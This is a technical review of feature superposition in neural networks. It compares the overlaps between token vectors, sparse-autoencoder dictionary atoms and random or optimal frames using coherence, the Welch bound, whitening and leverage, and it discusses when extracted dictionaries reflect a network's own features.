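The 1/d trend in the heads also does not show that training made the token vectors incoherent, because a head whose token vectors had random directions would fit the prediction almost perfectly. With 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, random unit vectors have a mean squared overlap of 0.00130, and the lowest possible value is 0.00128.

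The exponent of the loss does not establish the cause either. Wider models are usually also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the layers before the head contribute to the loss, probably at a similar rate. They also cite a model in which the loss falls as 1/d because many noisy parts of the network do the same task and their errors average out. A direct test would change the overlaps while keeping width and depth fixed. In the autoencoders, representing more features at the same width lowered the loss, but the comparison of language models included no such intervention.

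### A shared direction in the activations

A transformer's activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, rather than pointing equally often in all directions as random vectors do, so even unrelated words have similar activations. This property is called anisotropy, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) summarises its history. In 2018, Mu and Viswanath found that word embeddings share a large mean vector and a few other dominant directions, which reflect word frequency more than meaning. In 2019, Ethayarajh showed that anisotropy persists across the layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, models in which a word's vector depends on its context.

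A shared mean is enough to produce large overlaps. Write each vector as c + uᵢ, where c is the mean and the deviations uᵢ are perpendicular to c and to each other. If every deviation is r times as long as c, any two vectors overlap by

‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖uᵢ‖²) = 1/(1 + r²).

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures r in pretrained models by averaging the activations of each token type at each layer, then dividing the spread of these averages by the length of their common mean. In GPT-2, r is about 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last one, which corresponds to typical overlaps of about 0.61 and 0.92. In Gemma-2, r starts above 1 and settles between 0.6 and 0.7, which corresponds to overlaps of about 0.7. Random vectors in 768 dimensions typically overlap by only 0.04.

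Centring, which subtracts the mean from every vector, leaves only the overlaps between the deviations, which can be small. The same activations can therefore look extremely coherent or nearly incoherent depending on whether they are centred. The case for centring is strong for the output head, because the mean of its token vectors has no effect on the model's predictions. Adding the same vector to every token vector changes all the tokens' scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

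Liu and colleagues did not subtract the component that the vectors share. If it made up 10% of each vector's squared length, it would raise the mean squared overlap in 4,096 dimensions from about 0.0002 to 0.01. Some of the noise in their data may come from differences in this component between models.

A constant mean in the activations adds a fixed amount to each readout, which a bias can remove. This mean resembles the shared vector a* in the construction by Garg and colleagues, and that vector did not harm the readouts. High similarity between raw activations is therefore poor evidence that features interfere with each other.

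The effect of centring also depends on the measurement. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) recalculated a score for how activations from different languages mix in each other's neighbourhoods. Across 21 models, centring changed the score by at most 0.010 for single words and by up to 0.127 for sentences, whose activations are averages over many tokens. The largest shifts for sentences were in the most anisotropic models. Anisotropy also varies widely between models. Among the six recent models in *Kronecker Embeddings*, GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

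The cause of anisotropy is still unclear. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review several proposed causes, including the way training handles rare tokens, the use of the same matrix for input embeddings and output head, and the attention mechanism itself. They propose that training amplifies directions already prominent in the activations. In experiments on several models, such directions captured more of the training gradient than control directions did.

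Bernas and colleagues also tracked the input embeddings across training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, embeddings of frequent tokens moved less than those of rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between movement and the logarithm of frequency. The pattern was weaker in EuroBERT, which learns to fill in masked words and trains on a more balanced mix of languages. Token frequency thus affects the geometry, but how strongly depends on the training task and data.

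### Concepts that vary independently

Centring removes one shared direction but leaves the other dominant ones. Whitening goes further and rescales the centred space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) arrive at whitening from an argument about meaning.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as gender for "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The concept has a linear representation in the output head if the difference between the two token vectors has the same direction for every pair. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language (English or French) are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and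 "reine" cover all four combinations. English versus French and English versus Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once.

This definition suits some concepts better than others. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no obvious word pairs, and that a single pair can fit several concepts. For example, the step from "king" to "queen" could represent a change of gender, a change of first letter, or a move to the next lower playing card.

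Each concept has two directions. Let b_W be the difference between token vectors that measures concept W. Let a_W be the vector that, when added to the final activations, changes W but leaves every separable concept alone. Adding a_W must not alter the odds between two words that differ only in a separable concept Z, and these odds depend on the inner product of the activations with b_Z. Therefore

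⟨b_Z, a_W⟩ = 0.

This is zero interference in the sense used for linear readouts. It follows from the definition of a_W. It also holds under any inner product, because stretching the activations and undoing the stretch in the token vectors leaves their products unchanged.

The stretch, however, changes the overlap between b_W and b_Z without changing the predicted probabilities on which training depends. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalises this point by describing the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. A claim about angles needs a version that distinguishes a space from its stretched copies.

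Park and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with their causal inner product, which makes separable concepts perpendicular. To find it, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept says little about a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for instance, does not reveal whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, a suitable choice is

⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀΣ⁻¹v,

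where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. It equals the ordinary inner product after whitening. It also turns the measuring direction into the steering direction, since Σ⁻¹b_W points along a_W. In experiments with LLaMA-2, concepts such as gender, translation and country to capital had linear representations, and the separable ones were nearly perpendicular under this inner product.

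If a model has more than d concepts that all vary independently, some pairs must still overlap. The theory therefore describes an ideal case for a limited set of concepts and does not explain how a superposed dictionary fits many more.

A later paper, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". If v_animal and v_mammal are the vectors for a category and a subcategory, the theory predicts

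⟨v_animal, v_mammal − v_animal⟩ = 0.

The reason for this prediction is that narrowing the category from animals to mammals does not change whether the word denotes an animal. The paper tests the prediction on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 related concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

The prediction concerns the difference between the two vectors, and it implies that the vectors themselves have a cosine similarity of ‖v_animal‖/‖v_mammal‖. If the vector for mammals is 25% longer than the one for animals, that similarity is 0.8. A dictionary that listed both concepts would therefore be highly coherent, even if the theory were exactly right.

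### Random directions after whitening

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes that these results reveal anything about trained models. The post repeats the analysis of hierarchical concepts with the original code but different word lists. Joy and sadness appeared perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories filled with unrelated objects also passed the test, and the animal categories still passed when random numbers replaced the trained token vectors.

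The post explains this with a vocabulary of six letters. If the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". If the vector for a category is the average of its members, and each member has length one, then

⟨v_blegg, v_lant − v_blegg⟩ = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The orthogonality follows from the fact that every lant is also a blegg, so meaningless categories pass the test as well as real ones.

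Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all their token vectors perpendicular. But it equalises the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, so whitened vectors of equal length form a tight frame, whatever the model has learned. The post argues that the default expectation in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions is an overlap of about 1/√2,048, or 0.02. Only overlaps clearly below that value would show that separable concepts are closer to perpendicular than expected by chance.

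In a comment on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a co-author of the hierarchy paper noted that the plot for joy and sadness had not used an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, their cosine similarity was 0.22, about ten times the typical random value. The two vectors are therefore neither perpendicular nor opposite under the causal inner product.

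The reply also added control experiments, in which replacing the parent category with a random one destroyed the orthogonality. The author took this as evidence that high dimension alone does not produce the orthogonality. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, consider this contrast largely trivial. If v_mammal is perpendicular to a random parent vector v, the inner product of v with v_mammal − v is −‖v‖², which cannot be zero. For vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity is −0.71.

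Another control, which is harder to dismiss, involved shuffling the token vectors among the words. This preserved the orthogonality, as the example with bleggs predicts, because the subcategory's words still belonged to the parent category. When the vectors for parent and subcategory were estimated from separate sets of words, the shuffled vectors failed the test and the original ones still passed. Overlap between the word lists cannot explain this result, so the model must place different animal words along a common direction.

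This is good evidence that the geometry reflects meaning, but it does not support incoherence. The original vectors pass because the control detects a large, systematic overlap between related concepts: the component of v_mammal along v_animal is as long as v_animal itself. For concepts that vary independently, small overlaps after whitening are still hard to distinguish from the random baseline.

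Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested the causal inner product by mapping concept directions extracted in one language to another, with and without whitening, in 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening improved the match in 50.3% of cases. A control with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors improved it in 51.0%, so the covariance matrix's actual eigenvectors gave no measurable advantage. The test covers transfer between languages and does not rule out that separable concepts are perpendicular within one language.

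They also found that concept directions extracted from activations lie mostly where the token vectors vary little, whereas differences between token vectors lie where that variation is large. This is roughly what one would expect from the relation between a_W and b_W, since Σ⁻¹ amplifies directions of low variance. Overlaps measured in the output head may therefore be a poor guide to overlaps between the corresponding feature directions.

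Some researchers still interpret small overlaps as meaningful. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for example, treats near-zero causal inner products between languages as a sign of approximate separability. But random vectors in high dimensions also tend to have near-zero inner products, so large deviations from zero are more informative than values near it.

Theory suggests that training might favour perpendicular concepts even under the ordinary inner product. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows in a simplified model of next-token prediction that gradient descent can lead to nearly perpendicular representations of independent concepts, even though many other geometries would predict equally well. For image models, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives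 perpendicular concept directions from the requirement that a model handle new combinations of familiar concepts. Large language models may or may not meet the conditions of such theorems.

### Neural collapse with more tokens than dimensions

Image classifiers are the clearest case of training producing an incoherent set of directions. When they train long past zero error, they often undergo neural collapse, in which all images of a class end up with nearly the same final activations. The class means, measured from their common centre, form a regular simplex, and each class's readout direction aligns with its mean.

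A simplex with C corners needs C − 1 dimensions, so next-token prediction cannot produce one when the tokens far outnumber the dimensions. Token frequencies are also very unequal, many contexts allow several continuations, and language models rarely train long enough for a simplex to form. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, measured how much of the pattern still appears. They trained transformers with 30 architectures, from 64 to 1,024 dimensions wide and one to 12 layers deep, on simple synthetic children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. For each token, they averaged the final activations over all contexts in which it came next. These class means estimate the tokens' feature directions, and the output head contains their readouts.

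The average overlap between centred class means fell to about 0.001 as model size increased. Positive and negative overlaps cancel in this average, so a small value is weak evidence that individual overlaps are small. Any 29,233 centred vectors of equal length have an average overlap of −0.00003, however unevenly they are arranged. Wu and Papyan also found that the standard deviation of the overlaps, divided by their average, rose with model size. They suggest that interference becomes concentrated in certain pairs of tokens, but a falling average would raise this ratio even if the standard deviation stayed the same.

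Another of their measures, which avoids the cancellation, averages the logarithm of 1/distance over pairs of class means scaled to length one. The logarithm grows without limit as two means approach each other, so the measure is sensitive to close pairs. It fell steadily as the models grew, which indicates that the class means spread more evenly over the sphere.

The spread was also related to performance among models of the same size. Across 21 two-layer models that differed only in the order of their training data, this measure accounted for 49% of the variation in validation loss, compared with 22% for the variation in overlaps. These correlations come from small models trained on one synthetic dataset and do not show that a more even spread improves predictions.

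The alignment between readouts and class means did not develop consistently with size. This weakens the calculation by Liu and colleagues, which assumes that the activations predicting a token point along its readout. It also makes overlaps within the output head a poor guide to interference between tokens, because that interference also depends on the class means.

All these measurements concern the last layer, where the vocabulary provides a list of features. Lee and colleagues warn against applying the theorems about named concepts to earlier layers, because the proofs depend on the output head that immediately follows the last layer. Features in the middle of the network mostly have no names, so researchers have to extract a dictionary of them before they can measure how much they overlap.

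## Dictionaries extracted from pretrained models, compared with random and optimal ones

Sparse autoencoders provide such a dictionary for any layer. The overlaps between its atoms are easy to calculate, but they mean little without the values for random and optimal dictionaries of the same size. Published results for image and language models appear to conflict, mostly because they are based on different measures. In some, learned dictionaries are more coherent than random vectors, while in others the overlaps are small and shrink as models get wider.

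### Overlaps in an image model

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE to extract a dictionary of 32,000 atoms from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a 768-dimensional vector, with a few extra vectors for the whole image. The SAE used about eight atoms for each vector and accounted for more than 88% of the variance in activations from 1.4 million images.

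Fel and colleagues' first baseline was a set of random unit vectors of the same number and dimension, which has a μ of about 0.21. Their second approximated a Grassmannian frame, the arrangement with the smallest possible μ. No formula gives such a frame at this size, so they ran an optimisation algorithm for six hours on a GPU and reached μ = 0.066, compared with the Welch bound of 0.036.

An optimal dictionary of this size can therefore have a μ at least three times smaller than a random one. The recovery condition k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 holds for up to eight active atoms in the optimised dictionary, which is the number the SAE uses, but only up to two in the random dictionary.

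The learned dictionary was more coherent than either the random or the optimal one. Most of its atoms overlapped only weakly, but strong overlaps were much more common than among random vectors. Some atoms formed tight clusters, and a few pairs were nearly antipodal, so μ must be close to 1.

The singular values of the dictionary matrix A support the same conclusion. Their squares are the eigenvalues in the proof of the Welch bound, and the mean squared overlap is smallest when they are all equal. In the learned dictionary, the singular values fell off sharply, so the atoms are concentrated in some of the 768 dimensions and barely extend into others. If the atoms were spread evenly over half of the dimensions, for example, their mean squared overlap would be about 1/384 instead of 1/768.

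The clusters partly correspond to what the atoms are useful for. For each of three tasks (recognising objects, outlining them and estimating depth), Fel and colleagues selected the 100 atoms that contributed most. These atoms overlapped more with each other than randomly selected atoms did. The 50 atoms most important for outlining objects all responded along object boundaries and lay close together in the dictionary.

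Many antipodal pairs represent opposites, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. Fel and colleagues suggest that such a pair may be the two ends of one scale rather than two separate features. An SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs two opposite atoms to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. As in the small networks, these pairs raise μ to nearly 1 without necessarily causing much interference.

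Atoms that are often active together tend to overlap more, but the relationship is weak. Across all pairs, the correlation between co-activation and overlap was 0.28, so co-activation accounted for about 8% of the variation in overlap. Even this weak relationship may come from the method. The sum of co-activation times overlap over all pairs equals the total squared length of the reconstructed activations, which cannot be negative. Fel and colleagues therefore suspect that any linear reconstruction tends to produce a positive correlation. The argument is suggestive but not a proof, because the sum includes each atom's overlap with itself and a correlation also subtracts the averages.

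The SAE's design makes the comparison with the baselines harder to interpret. SAEs trained twice on the same data often find different atoms. To make the result more stable, Fel and colleagues required every atom to be a weighted average of real activations. This rules out many incoherent dictionaries, because atoms can only point in directions that such averages can reach. If the activations share a large mean, the atoms can contain it too, which raises their overlaps. The antipodal pairs show that not every atom contains a large shared mean, since two vectors with the same large component cannot point in opposite directions. But a shared component could still explain some of the strong positive overlaps.

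One could find out how much of the coherence comes from the SAE by training the same kind of SAE on an untrained model. Borobia and colleagues analysed such a control for a language model, but used a measure based on interference instead of overlap.

### Leverage

Borobia and colleagues judged their small networks by the mean squared interference under the best linear readouts, divided by the floor, its smallest possible value. The same ratio, written R here, can be calculated for any dictionary, and it depends only on a quantity called leverage. The leverage of atom i is

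hᵢ = aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ.

To see why, take any readout b with ⟨b, aᵢ⟩ = 1. The squared interference from all other features, each at strength 1, adds up to

Σ ⟨b, aⱼ⟩² = bᵀAAᵀb − 1,

where the sum leaves out feature i. This total is smallest for b = (AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ/hᵢ, and its smallest value is 1/hᵢ − 1. A feature with leverage 1 can thus be read without any interference, while a feature with leverage 1/2 has a total squared interference of at least 1.

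The leverages of all atoms add up to d, so one feature can only gain leverage at the expense of others. Averaging the smallest interference over all features and dividing by the floor gives

R = d/(m(m − d)) · (Σ 1/hᵢ − m).

For a fixed total leverage, the sum of 1/hᵢ is smallest when every atom has the same leverage, d/m, which makes R exactly 1. R exceeds 1 only when leverage is uneven, and most of the excess comes from atoms with very low leverage because 1/hᵢ grows quickly as hᵢ approaches zero.

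The three colour directions in a plane each have a leverage of 2/3, so R = 1. If two vectors are instead identical and the third is perpendicular to them, the leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. They still add up to 2, but the sum of 1/hᵢ rises from 4.5 to 5 and R rises to 4/3.

Leverage is closely related to the dimensionality that Elhage and colleagues calculated for their pentagons and antipodal pairs. For unit vectors, a feature with dimensionality Dᵢ has a total squared interference of 1/Dᵢ − 1 when it is read out along its own direction. Leverage uses the best readout instead, so it is never smaller than the dimensionality, and the two are equal in a tight frame of unit vectors.

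Stretching the whole space changes the angles between atoms but not their leverages, because the best readouts change to compensate. R therefore depends less on the choice of inner product than overlaps do, but it does depend on the lengths of the atoms, which caused most of the high values in the small networks. Borobia and colleagues therefore scaled every atom in the extracted dictionaries to length one, so that only the atoms' directions can raise R.

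### Forty matrices from language models

Borobia and colleagues calculated R for 40 published matrices with between 576 and 4,096 dimensions and between 4.5 and 85 atoms per dimension. Twenty-four are decoders of SAEs for models such as Qwen3-8B, Pythia-160m and SmolLM2-135M. The other 16 are the MLP down-projections of LFM2.5-350M, a language model that combines attention with convolutions. Each layer's MLP is a block of neurons, and each column of its down-projection is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active.

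Seven random dictionaries with the same shapes as the published matrices had values of R between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 published matrices had higher values, from 1.0055 to 1.2018. So even with the best linear readouts, features in the published matrices interfere more on average than random directions would.

Layer 17 of Qwen3-8B has the highest R, 1.20, with a dictionary of 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions. A dictionary of this size would have about the same R if half its atoms had 1.4 times the average leverage and the other half had 0.6 times. With 64 randomly chosen features active at strength 1, the typical interference on a reading would then be about 0.10 for the high-leverage atoms and 0.16 for the low-leverage ones, compared with 0.12 if all leverages were equal. An R of 1.20 therefore means moderately more interference on most inputs than equal leverages would give, unless a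 few atoms have much lower leverage than the rest.

R also varied by layer. In the Qwen models, it was highest for dictionaries from the middle layers and lowest for those from the deepest layer measured. That lowest value was 1.0178 for Qwen3-8B. SmolLM2 instead had its lowest value, 1.0105, in layer 3, and its value in the deepest layer was 1.0319.

The number of atoms mattered less. Three dictionaries for the same layer of Pythia-160m had about 4,000, 33,000 and 66,000 atoms, and their values of R were 1.067, 1.075 and 1.073. The standard deviation of leverage, as a fraction of its mean, rose from 0.28 to 0.47. Atoms with unusually high leverage increase the standard deviation but hardly affect the sum of 1/hᵢ, so a larger dictionary can have much more uneven leverage without much more average interference.

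An SAE's training rewards accurate reconstruction with few atoms but doesn't require even leverage, which helps explain why a trained dictionary does worse than a random one. As in K-SVD, giving two similar patterns an atom each can reduce the error even though the atoms then interfere.

### Inputs on which a linear readout must fail

Low leverage also limits how many features can be active before some input defeats every linear readout. An atom with low leverage can be rebuilt from the other atoms with small coefficients:

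aᵢ = Σ zⱼaⱼ, where the smallest possible Σ zⱼ² is hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

Moving the terms with negative coefficients to the left gives two combinations with identical activations. No readout can distinguish them, even though only the left one contains feature i. If features can only be present or absent, each combination is an average of several such inputs. A linear threshold rule that classified all of those inputs correctly would also classify both averages correctly, which is impossible because the averages have identical activations.

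Borobia and colleagues turn this into a bound. If hᵢ is at most 1/2, some input with at most k active features defeats every linear rule for feature i once

k ≥ 1 + √((m − 1)hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)).

When all leverages are equal, the right-hand side is 1 plus the inverse of the Welch bound, or about 67 for d = 4,096 and m = 65,536. Every dictionary has at least one atom with average or lower leverage, so no dictionary of this size can keep all features linearly readable on every input with up to 68 active features. The best guarantee from coherence covers inputs with up to 33 active features, so the limit for an ideal dictionary lies between 33 and 68.

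In the published matrices, this bound guaranteed a failure at between 13 and 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than in the matching random dictionaries. The actual difference could be smaller or larger, because the bound is only an upper limit on how many active features can be read. For example, in small random codes with 400 neurons and 800 features, evenly distributed leverage gives a bound of about 29, but the true limit was 8.9.

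These failures require particular combinations of features, which may never occur in real text. The Pythia SAEs use 64 atoms at a time, but in 768 dimensions, even perfectly uniform leverage guarantees a failure at about 30. Some unreadable combinations are therefore unavoidable at the sparsity SAEs normally use. Borobia and colleagues also point out that R and the failure bound come from the same leverages, so the agreement between them is not independent evidence. They did not test whether a higher R makes steering or other uses of a dictionary less effective.

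### The effect of training the model

The research group EleutherAI has published SAEs for SmolLM2-135M and for an untrained, randomly initialised copy of it. Both sets of SAEs were trained on the same data with the same method, for the same ten layers and with 64 atoms per dimension. If SAE training were the main cause of uneven leverage, both sets should have similar values of R.

| Dictionary | R |
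|---|---|
| Random vectors, all shapes | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| SAEs for the untrained copy of SmolLM2 | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| SAEs for the trained SmolLM2 | 1.0105 or higher |
| All 40 published matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

The trained model had the higher value in all ten layers, so most of its excess over random vectors must come from what training did to the activations. A small part probably comes from the SAE, since even the dictionaries for the untrained copy had higher values than random vectors. The lowest value among the 40 matrices, 1.0055, falls within the range for the untrained copy, although it belongs to a different model. When a dictionary's value is that close to 1, comparing it with random vectors cannot show that the model's training made any difference.

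This is the strongest evidence so far that training a language model makes its extracted dictionary less even, but it comes from one small model and doesn't show which effect of training is responsible. A trained model's activations contain more meaningful features than an untrained model's, but they may also have a larger shared mean or a few dimensions with unusually high variance. Any of these could change how an SAE distributes its atoms. Atoms that are never active add uncertainty because they change the leverage of all the others without affecting what the SAE computes.

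### Mean overlap and model width

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about incoherence in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They propose that different models often represent the same data in similar ways because they share a sparse list of features for each input, although they give these features different directions. Overlaps between the directions make the models' representations less alike, so wider models should agree more because they have room for smaller overlaps.

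To test this, they trained SAEs on 30 sets of activations from 24 models, including six language models, with widths from 512 to 3,072 dimensions. The inputs were pictures and their captions. For language models, they averaged the middle layer's activations over all the tokens of a caption. The mean absolute overlap between atoms fell consistently as width increased. The pattern held for three datasets, for dictionaries of 8,192 and 16,384 atoms, and for 32, 64 and 128 active atoms.

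As with the token vectors in output heads, random vectors would produce the same pattern. Their mean absolute overlap at width d is about √(2/(πd)), which falls from 0.035 at the smallest width in the study to 0.014 at the largest. Dividing each model's mean overlap by this value would show whether its atoms are more or less spread out than random ones. The effect of width is also hard to separate from that of model type here, because every set of activations with more than 1,280 dimensions comes from a text model.

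Bangachev and colleagues report higher overlaps for SAEs that use more active atoms, which suggests that the dictionaries are not entirely random. The overlap expected in a random dictionary depends only on d, so the number of active atoms must affect how the SAE arranges its dictionary.

They also measured overlaps between the raw activations for different inputs, and these did not fall with width. This rules out the explanation that all vectors in a wider model are closer to perpendicular. But it does not show that the dictionaries are unusually incoherent, because raw activations can overlap for other reasons. Two pictures may share features, and a large shared mean keeps overlaps high in any number of dimensions. The SAEs began training with the mean of the data in a separate bias vector, so their atoms did not need to represent it.

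### A coherence assumption that real dictionaries cannot meet

The theory behind these experiments requires the overlap between features to be small for every pair, not just on average. Bangachev and colleagues assume that μ is far below 1/k, where k is the number of active features, to limit how much two inputs can resemble each other merely because their features overlap. If each input has k active features with strengths around 1/√k, there are about k² pairs of features, and each pair adds at most μ/k to the inner product of the two activations. The total is at most about kμ, which must stay below 1 for their argument to work.

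The Welch bound shows whether this is possible. The largest SAEs in the study have m = 16,384 and k = 128, so 1/k is about 0.008. The following table gives the smallest possible values of μ and kμ.

| Dimensions | Mean absolute overlap of random vectors | Welch bound | Smallest possible kμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 4.5 |
| 1,280 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 3.4 |
| 3,072 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 2.1 |
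| 4,096 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 1.7 |

Even an optimal dictionary fails the condition at all of these widths. Bringing μ below 1/128 with 16,384 atoms would take more than 8,192 dimensions, and making it far smaller would take even more. With k = 32, which Bangachev and colleagues used for text models in their main experiment, an optimal dictionary in 3,072 dimensions could reach kμ = 0.5. A random dictionary of the same size would have a kμ of about 3.3.

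The explanation of why models agree may still be right for most inputs, because the bound kμ describes the worst case. If the signs of the overlaps vary, the typical total is only about 1/√d, or 0.036 for d = 768. An assumption about the mean squared overlap, together with a limit on how strongly the active features are related, would fit real dictionaries better than one about μ.

### What each measure can miss

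A dictionary made of several copies of one orthonormal basis has the least possible mean squared overlap, even though μ = 1 and the duplicated features are impossible to tell apart. Borobia and colleagues use this example to show that R also fails to detect duplicates, since every atom has the same leverage and R is therefore 1.

The following table compares such a dictionary with others of the same size. The sixteen mutually unbiased bases are the nearly optimal dictionary from compressed sensing. The dictionary in the last row consists of random vectors with a shared component added, as in the construction by Garg and colleagues with λ = 3, and then scaled to length one.

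| Dictionary with d = 4,096 and m = 65,536 | μ | Mean absolute overlap | Mean squared overlap | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen copies of one basis | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00023 | 1 |
| Sixteen mutually unbiased bases | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.00023 | 1 |
| Random vectors | about 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.00024 | about 1 |
| Random vectors with a shared component | about 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 | about 1 |

The useless dictionary with sixteen copies looks by far the best when measured by mean absolute overlap, and the nearly optimal one looks worse than a random one. For a given mean squared overlap, the mean absolute overlap is largest when all overlaps are equal and falls when a few pairs have most of the overlap. A low value can therefore indicate duplicated atoms.

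R has a different limitation. It hardly changes when all atoms share a large component, because the best readouts are nearly perpendicular to that component. R is therefore a reasonable measure of interference but a poor measure of coherence. A dictionary could have an R of 1.01, close to the lowest values that Borobia and colleagues found, even if all its atoms overlapped strongly.

The average is also easier to optimise than the maximum. In experiments with 16 to 64 dimensions, Borobia and colleagues adjusted dictionaries directly by gradient descent. Minimising the mean squared overlap produced a nearly perfect tight frame in all 36 runs. When they instead minimised a smooth approximation of the largest interference between two features, the largest interference remained about three times the Welch bound. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because equiangular tight frames do not exist for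 most sizes.

Given these differences, the results for pretrained models are consistent with each other. Suppose a dictionary of the size used for DINOv2 consists of groups of 32 atoms, where atoms in the same group overlap by 0.5 and atoms in different groups overlap like random vectors. Only one pair in a thousand belongs to the same group, so the mean absolute overlap is less than 2% above its random value and would still fall with width, as Bangachev and colleagues found. The mean squared overlap is almost a fifth higher than for random vectors, and μ rises from 0.21 to at least 0.5, which gives the distribution the heavy tail that Fel and colleagues observed. If some groups are larger than others, atoms in the larger groups share the available dimensions with more neighbours and have less leverage, so R rises above 1.

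Clusters of uneven size could thus produce all three results, although nobody has yet measured μ, mean overlap and leverage on the same set of dictionaries. None of the comparisons with random vectors found a pretrained model's dictionary more incoherent than random. The dictionaries from DINOv2 and the 40 language-model matrices were less incoherent than random.

Nearly all of this evidence depends on SAEs, which could create clusters by splitting one feature into several similar atoms. The 16 down-projections of LFM2.5 are an exception, because their columns are the model's own weights. Their R was also higher than that of random vectors in every layer, so SAEs cannot be the only source of uneven leverage. But each column belongs to a neuron, and a polysemantic neuron's column is not the direction of any single feature.

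## Whether an extracted dictionary shows the network's own features

Overlaps between SAE atoms are evidence about a network only if the atoms point in nearly the same directions as the network's features. Suppose two features are perpendicular and each has an atom with cosine similarity c to it. In the worst case, the two atoms overlap by 2c√(1 − c²), which is 0.28 for c = 0.99 and 0.96 for c = 0.8. Researchers often count a feature as recovered when c is above 0.7 or 0.8, so a dictionary can pass this test even if the overlaps between its atoms are very different from those between the features.

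Random errors have the opposite effect: they can make a dictionary look more incoherent than the network's features are. If each atom deviates from its feature in an independent random direction, the overlap between two features shrinks by a factor of about c², where c is the cosine similarity between an atom and its feature. At c = 0.8, an overlap of 0.5 becomes 0.32.

### What recovery theorems assume

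Features are identifiable if the activations determine them, apart from their order. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) points out that without identifiability, a claim to have learned the true features is meaningless. Classical recovery theorems usually assume that a true dictionary exists and is already incoherent, so measuring incoherence with an SAE is circular. If the features are coherent, the theorems don't guarantee recovery, and the measured overlaps could be small or large.

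Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse an SAE that has the same weights in its encoder and decoder and no sparsity penalty. They prove that the true feature directions are an optimal solution if almost every input contains at most one feature and no two directions have a positive overlap. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can avoid positive overlap, so the theorem does not cover a dictionary with 16 features per dimension.

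With more active features, the coefficients can be wrong even when the atoms are right. In one of their examples, which has the same geometry as the three colours in a plane, the overlaps between the atoms are correct, but features with values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 get coefficients of 0.3, 0 and 0.

Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique when the SAE has as many atoms as there are features, but this fails in at least one case. An SAE with two opposite atoms along each of any d perpendicular axes can rebuild every activation perfectly, whatever the features are, because one atom of each pair supplies the coordinate along its axis. If the true features also form d perpendicular antipodal pairs, every rotation of them is an equally good solution. Without a limit on sparsity, perfect reconstruction is therefore not evidence of the features' directions.

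Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for a wider family of methods in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They show that zero loss is possible with atoms that match none of the true features. Their analysis treats features one at a time, which is accurate only if the average input has far fewer than one active feature, whereas SAEs for language models typically use dozens of active features per input.

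They also show that the loss at the true features is at most (mM)² times the loss of an SAE that outputs zero, where M is the largest overlap. With m = 65,536 and M = 1/64, as in the mutually unbiased bases, this factor is about a million. The bound is tighter for more incoherent dictionaries, but at realistic sizes it is too loose to show that the true features achieve a lower loss than outputting zero.

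*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) proves a more positive result, that a modified training method recovers all features of a certain statistical model. The method adjusts the bias of each atom until the atom is active at a chosen frequency. An atom can learn a feature that occurs with frequency f if the atom's own frequency lies between f and the smaller of √f and d·f, up to logarithmic factors. Since the true feature frequencies are unknown, the practical version gives groups of atoms different target frequencies, from 10% of inputs down to 0.01%.

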